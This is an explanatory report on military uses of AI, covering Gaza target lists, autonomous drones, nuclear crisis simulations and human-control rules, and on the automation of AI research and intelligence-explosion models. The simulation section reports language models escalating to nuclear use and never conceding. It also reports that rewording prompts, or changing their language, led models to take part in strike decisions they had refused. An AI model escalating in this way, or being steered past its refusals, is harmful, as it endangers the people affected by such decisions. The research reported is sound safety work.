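In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described another system, Lavender. According to Fortune's account of their report (2024), Lavender had listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and was about 90% accurate. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), a source said staff normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

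At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 180 targets an hour. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking their sex would have caught only the women. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which reproduces the full article, reports that the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit published a book in 2021 arguing for a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets. The book described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

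The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must independently check each target. The denial is hard to reconcile with the military's earlier claim, reported by OPB, that the Gospel had helped it identify enemy combatants.

The IDF described what its rules require, while the magazine's sources described what they said happened. Both accounts could be true, since a rule can require an independent check without ensuring that the check is a good one. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. It also says the evidence suggests that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

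### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the main pressure to automate drones has come from jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and the signal often fails near the target, where jamming tends to be strongest. Some drones therefore carry software that tracks a vehicle the pilot has picked out on the screen and steers the drone into it even if the signal fails.

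Suppose such a drone flies at 25 metres per second and loses its link 500 metres from the target. For the last 20 seconds, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up or the soldiers try to surrender. Humans would lose much more control if the drone searched an area and chose its own target. But a drone that can recognise and follow a vehicle already has much of the equipment it would need to choose one.

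Armies can sometimes avoid this despite jamming. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The pilot stays in control to the end, but the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also influence a war by advising the people who run it. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two early studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

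Payne had three newer models play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each of 329 turns, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could bluff. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

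| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions, while Gemini's was deliberate. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

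GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would still have thought it cautious.

These percentages are not estimates of how often AI advisers would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. There were only 21 games, newer models have replaced the three that played, and a game with a winner may reward aggression. The models also played only against one another, so the games do not show whether people would have escalated less.

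A later study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), tested nine models on a game in which only one country has nuclear weapons and launching them wins immediately. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The study then varied only the language of the prompt, and its full title suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a recommendation to strike. A model that refuses to discuss a nuclear strike in one test may therefore still recommend one when the question is asked differently.

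### Rules on human involvement

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from review if people supervise them.

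Hawley's experience suggests that a rule this general may have little effect. For about 20 years, American missile defences had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. Hawley says officials could claim to meet the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, but the resolution did not restrict any weapon.

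Suppliers can also limit how the military uses their AI. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which it said current AI was not reliable enough to control. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and did not accept that a contractor should restrict military operations. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Such limits are effective only if the military cannot easily switch to a less restrictive supplier.

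After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he gave a narrower version of the agreement, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

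The broader version might rule out a drone that finishes an attack alone. Under the narrower one, a president could order an offensive and let software choose every target. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xi publicly called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global AI rules (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

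Two months earlier, the countries had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). These measures could help prevent an accidental attack from starting a war, but they do not require either military to keep a person in the strike chain.

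### Would a country without military AI be outmatched?

Hendrycks and colleagues are largely right about automation in missile defence, although Patriot's early software was far simpler than modern AI. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. When the Air Force took control of Patriot launches in 2003, it effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to request permission before a ballistic missile arrives. The case shows that a military can take authority back from an automated weapon in wartime, but doing so did little harm here because there were no more missiles to stop.

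The argument is weaker for target lists. Reviewing each of 37,000 people for 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds would take about 12,300 hours, or a month for 50 analysts working eight hours a day. An army that did this would attack more slowly and lose some targets that moved, but it would not be defenceless. It could also use AI to gather the evidence and give analysts enough time to examine it.

Commanders have their own reasons to want weapons they can control, because a weapon that fires at the wrong moment can kill their own troops or start a battle they did not want. Patriot's mistakes killed allied airmen, and the military responded with inquiries and tighter control. As in the example of the two delivery firms, people want control more when they suffer the consequences of errors. Commanders suffer much less when their army mistakenly bombs civilians on the other side, so their self-interest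 protects those civilians less.

Governments have so far treated nuclear command as an exception. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country whose submarines could retaliate after a first strike has less reason to automate this decision, because its leaders can wait to find out what has happened.

There is also pressure to reduce human control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. Even if a president keeps the final decision, software may produce the warning and recommend the response. A president who believed that missiles would arrive within minutes would have little time to check either.

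## How AI research is being automated, and how much faster it has become

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, AI already does much of the work that could lead to recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't easily tell how much faster these companies have become, because most of the evidence is internal.

### One cycle of research

Suppose a team wants a model to learn more from the same amount of text. A researcher has an idea, perhaps to show the model the most difficult documents last. Someone writes the code, tests the idea on a small model and works out whether any improvement is real or luck. If it is real, the team uses the idea in a full training run, which can take three months or more, and evaluates the finished model. AI now does some of the work at every stage, but it is better at some stages than others.

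Chan and colleagues describe an early automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. In some situations, AI is also better than human experts at predicting which ideas will work. Google says its staff use AI to help generate research ideas, and that how much they use it depends on the task.

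AI has gone furthest in writing code, and this changes which ideas researchers test. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes findings by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. One Anthropic researcher said that some ideas used to go untested because coding just one could take up to two days, and that people try far more of them with AI's help.

Agents can also run the experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do this for both human and AI researchers. The model received a plain-language description of each experiment, wrote the program, ran it on a specialised chip and reported the results.

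AI is weaker at judging what a result means. In the same study, the best human researchers first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result held. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

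OpenAI uses agents to help train its future models, but people still seem to do the most important parts of training. METR found that AI at Anthropic cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to those parts, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

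In evaluation, AI can check work against known rules. Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for cheating in every run of their study, then confirmed the flagged cases by hand. Designing a good evaluation is harder for it. METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

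### Why code counts and self-reports mislead

Anthropic has published the most detailed company figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI, but that statement includes no comparable number.

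The 80% figure does not mean that research has become five times faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, three for writing code and seven for running experiments, discussing the results and waiting for computers. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project still takes 7.3 weeks, so the team works only about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave seven weeks of work. The example is a little too pessimistic because it assumes that the team runs the same experiments as before, when faster coding could let it try more ideas.

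Another problem with counting lines of code is that AI may write longer programs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The 26% figure is more informative because it counts completed work. But companies probably give AI the easiest tasks first, so its share of the value could be smaller than its share of the work.

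Asking staff how much AI helps them is not much better. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. They answered with emoji reactions on Slack, an office messaging service, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa.

METR has good reason to be careful with people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

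Programming agents have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown no longer applies. In a follow-up, METR (2026) collected newer data that pointed towards a speed-up. It could not measure the effect reliably, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and those developers may well have been the ones AI helped most. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still relevant, because the Anthropic poll has no measured times to check its answers against.

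An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff had similar weaknesses. METR (2026) concluded in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### Longer tasks

Tests can measure which tasks AI systems complete, instead of relying on self-reports. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls to 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. To estimate the time horizon, METR times people on a large set of tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks.

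The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold per year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

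A company cannot rely on a model with a 27-hour horizon to do every 27-hour job alone, because the model would fail half of the test tasks of that length, and much real research has no answer that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in code and mathematics, where such checks are easy. It is harder to use for choosing a new research direction, where success may take months to show.

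METR therefore added tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, for example. Kapoor, who with Narayanan argued that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn directly tested how well people and AI models judge which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. They used eight open-ended AI research problems, including choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Opus 4.8 wrote all the code for both people and models, so programming skill could not decide the result.

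They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human benchmark. The main measure was the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = hours of computing the expert needs ÷ hours the model needs to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It needed roughly 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40 hours. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, including the expert's pay.

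The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the quality of the models' final solutions, relative to the experts', doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. So models have quickly become better at reaching a good solution early, while their final solutions are improving at about the old rate. The first trend matters a great deal to a company short of compute, but the second is a better guide if the next advance requires a solution that nobody has found yet.

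None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the scientific literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything new either. Of their solutions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to show whether humans or AI have original ideas.

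The problems were also tidier than research at a leading company. Participants saw a score after each experiment, whereas real researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scores from four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts had worked with scores. The study did not test whether AI can choose a problem worth working on.

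### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company could have excellent AI researchers without improving its models any faster, for instance because new ideas had become harder to find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure the overall effect on the pace of improvement.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the data as benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, but it saw their scores.

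Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The published part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| How METR analysed the scores | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
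|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the wider range from 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects how much is unknown. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later improvement look too large, or the company may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

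Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it hard to argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Claude Mythos model and then continued at the old pace. That argument was still possible with public models alone.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, if progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration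 over the next year.

The 80% is the weakest of the main figures. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute that goes into testing ideas. Researchers who can try more ideas need more of it, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to provide it. Tadepalli uses a simple model of how the two combine:

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

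If AI quadrupled the researchers' output and nothing else changed, software progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadrupled its research compute, progress would be 4 times as fast, and AI's direct help would explain well under half of the increase. Tadepalli puts AI's share at Anthropic below 50%. That estimate assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute roughly in step with AI's help, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. Some of the gain from the extra compute could arguably be attributed to AI too, if AI's help made the compute worth buying.

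Readers cannot settle the question because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

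METR was fairly open about the limits of its independence. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also disclosed that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

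### How twelve times can become two

The employees' estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of 2 measure different things, and both could be roughly right. Cotra (2026) explains how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She is better known for a naive extrapolation from the assessment that reaches superintelligence within a year.

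A model's capability depends on both training compute and software. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. Improving software requires both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they have to work four times as fast to double the pace of software progress, and nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra then raises the estimate to account for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up, and concludes that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of overall progress.

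This is close to the 12 in the staff poll, but the match is weak evidence because Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and the poll could easily be too high. The calculation is more useful for explaining how AI could change a researcher's working day much more than it speeds up progress.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well OpenAI's models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Models learn to make these predictions in pre-training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards, even though publishing the figures helps competitors.

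Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss, or log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities to get the loss. A lower loss is better.

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40% and the later model 47%.

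Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the 13 models in OpenAI's data. Until early 2026, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models became far more capable in those years, mostly through post-training and the shift to reasoning, neither of which the loss measures. Because the loss missed so much progress before 2026, it will exaggerate how sharply the overall pace has changed since.

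The data are also in doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and scores based on different tokens may not be comparable. That could distort the older scores but would not obviously explain a change in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Raschka mentions that developers can still gain from working out how much code to include in training. A model trained on more code could do better on this test without becoming much better at anything else.

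Even if the acceleration is real, OpenAI's chart does not show what caused it. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a great many fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. That suggests the improvement in 2026 came before AI was making many such discoveries.

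## The mathematics of AI that improves AI

If AI did all the research at a company, each improvement in software would strengthen the research workforce, but the next improvement would probably be harder to find. Progress would accelerate or slow down depending on which effect was stronger.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the main case that this loop could take off on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson answered sceptics who pointed to the slow pace of chip-making by arguing that better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers.

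### One paper a month

In a toy example, a company starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Once the company has enough papers, it can make its AI twice as efficient and so run twice as many researchers on the same chips. The first doubling takes two papers. The pace after that depends on how many more papers each later doubling takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if ideas get much harder to find | Months | Papers needed if ideas get slightly harder to find | Months |
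|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, but the company has only twice as many researchers, so progress slows. In the second, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, so progress speeds up. If each doubling needed twice as many papers, every doubling would take two months.

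### The loop as an equation

Chan and colleagues describe the same process with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1-β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. The equation leaves out compute and data, which could also limit progress.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

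The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 1, the number of researchers stays the same and software quality is growing by 40% a year. Once quality has doubled, it will grow by only 20% a year.

With human researchers, E depends on how many people the company hires. With full automation, it depends on the software. If better software halves the cost of running an AI researcher, the company can run twice as many, so Chan and colleagues assume that E is proportional to A. They admit that this is less certain when the software makes each AI researcher more capable instead of cheaper, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives the loop equation, in which c is a constant:

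dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ-β)

The percentage growth rate is then c × A^(λ-β), which rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. The ratio of the two is the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ β

r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, growth in a fully automated loop speeds up. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, it slows. For example, if r is 0.7, a company needs 2.7 times as many researchers to keep up its growth rate after quality doubles, but full automation gives it only twice as many, so growth slows. If r is 1.4, the company needs only 1.6 times as many, so growth speeds up.

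Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the exponent 1+λ-β, but here r always means the ratio λ/β. The exponent and the ratio pass 1 at the same point but can otherwise differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 (10 trillion) tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 (500,000) tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day:

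10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers

Chan and colleagues think the true number could be ten times lower or higher, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top human researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, even 10 million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would devote all its computing power for running models to research, leaving none for its customers.

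It is hard to say how much faster progress would be if a company replaced 2,000 people with 20 million equally good AI researchers. The company would have 10,000 times as much labour, so according to the first equation, progress would be 100 times as fast if λ were 0.5 and 10,000 times as fast if λ were 1. With the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use in their main example, progress would be about 400,000 times as fast, which is absurd.

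Eth and Davidson expect much less. They guess that software efficiency, which they thought was doubling about every six months, might double every month or two once AI took over the research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations may fail for extremely large workforces.

### Ten times as fast in 17 months

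The main example in Chan and colleagues' paper starts at today's pace, without this initial jump, and shows how the loop would change that pace. It uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly training becomes twice as efficient through better software. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months.
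3. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and the ninth takes only about two weeks.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The result is very different if r is lower, even with the same first doubling of 4.5 months:

| λ | β | r | Software quality after about 17 months | Growth rate by then |
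|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | About 500 times the starting level | 11 times the starting rate |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 times | Unchanged |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.7 | 7 times | 0.4 times |

Progress can be very fast at first even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software quality takes only a month because the new AI workforce is so large. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including gains from more and better hardware, but it would happen when AI was already good enough to replace the researchers who develop it.

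How fast the loop speeds up also depends on the individual values of λ and β, not just on r. If λ and β were both half as large as in the main example, r would still be 1.39, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. Forecasts therefore need good estimates of λ and β separately.

### Estimates of r

The values in the main example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. To estimate r, researchers compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. The paper gives central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the data are compatible with a loop that fades.

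Earlier estimates by Epoch AI, which Eth and Davidson collected, also varied widely. The central figure was 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* argues that software research in general is probably the closest available stand-in for AI research. Because the figures differ so much, an estimate for AI depends heavily on which kind of software AI research most resembles.

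The λ of 1.40 is suspicious in itself. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers might help each other that much, but a simpler explanation is that something else was also speeding up progress.

AI companies were rapidly adding compute during the years the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from compute. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimates of r too high for a period in which compute grew slowly or not at all, which is the assumption behind a software intelligence explosion.

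Some better algorithms also pay off only in larger training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = compute × (algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller)

If compute is 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds no capability. As long as compute kept growing, researchers might never notice this ceiling. They would find it only when AI was producing better algorithms than the available chips could use.

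Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate based on AI companies' staff and compute. If compute accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in research output, a company that adds only researchers gets about a third of the benefit. Under this assumption, the effective returns fell about threefold, to below 1. There is little evidence on how far companies could work around a shortage of compute.

Other problems could bias r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. This misses researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas were useful, but including those fields could add many people who contributed nothing. Most estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one.

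The true r could also be higher than the estimates, most of which leave out gains from post-training and from better tools for AI agents. Making AIs more capable could also help research more than running more of them, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

On balance, the estimates make a loop with r above 1 plausible but do not show that it is likely. Ho and Whitfill describe the existing data and assumptions as "shakier than most people realize". They would prefer experiments, such as randomly assigning research teams different compute budgets and comparing their progress.

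### How strong the loop is today

The loop equation describes research without people. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has already reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI's improvements to itself are enough to make progress speed up without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Companies can investigate this while people are still doing research.

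Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

The first number is the same ratio as r, except that research effort includes compute as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This is lower than Ho and Whitfill's main estimates.

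The third number, about 6.5, comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used at Anthropic. It means that making algorithms roughly 15% more efficient raises a model's score by one point. For improvement to sustain itself, that extra point has to make research about 15% more productive. If it adds less, each round of improvement contributes less than the one before.

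Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' speed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The staff probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure is likely to be lower still.

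On these numbers, the loop has a strength of about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5), below the threshold of 1. But that is an average over a period in which AI went from being of little use to researchers to writing most of their code, so the figure for the latest models could be much higher. Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at about 12 times in October 2026. If both polls were accurate and measured the same thing, the rise from 4 to 12 would exceed 15% per point, enough to pass the threshold, unless the models had gained about eight points or more in between. Neither poll is reliable enough to show that the loop has passed it. Both also asked about people's own work, which is only one of the things research needs.

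Two of the paper's authors say in a note for METR that the effect of more capable AI on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the calculation. They found several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

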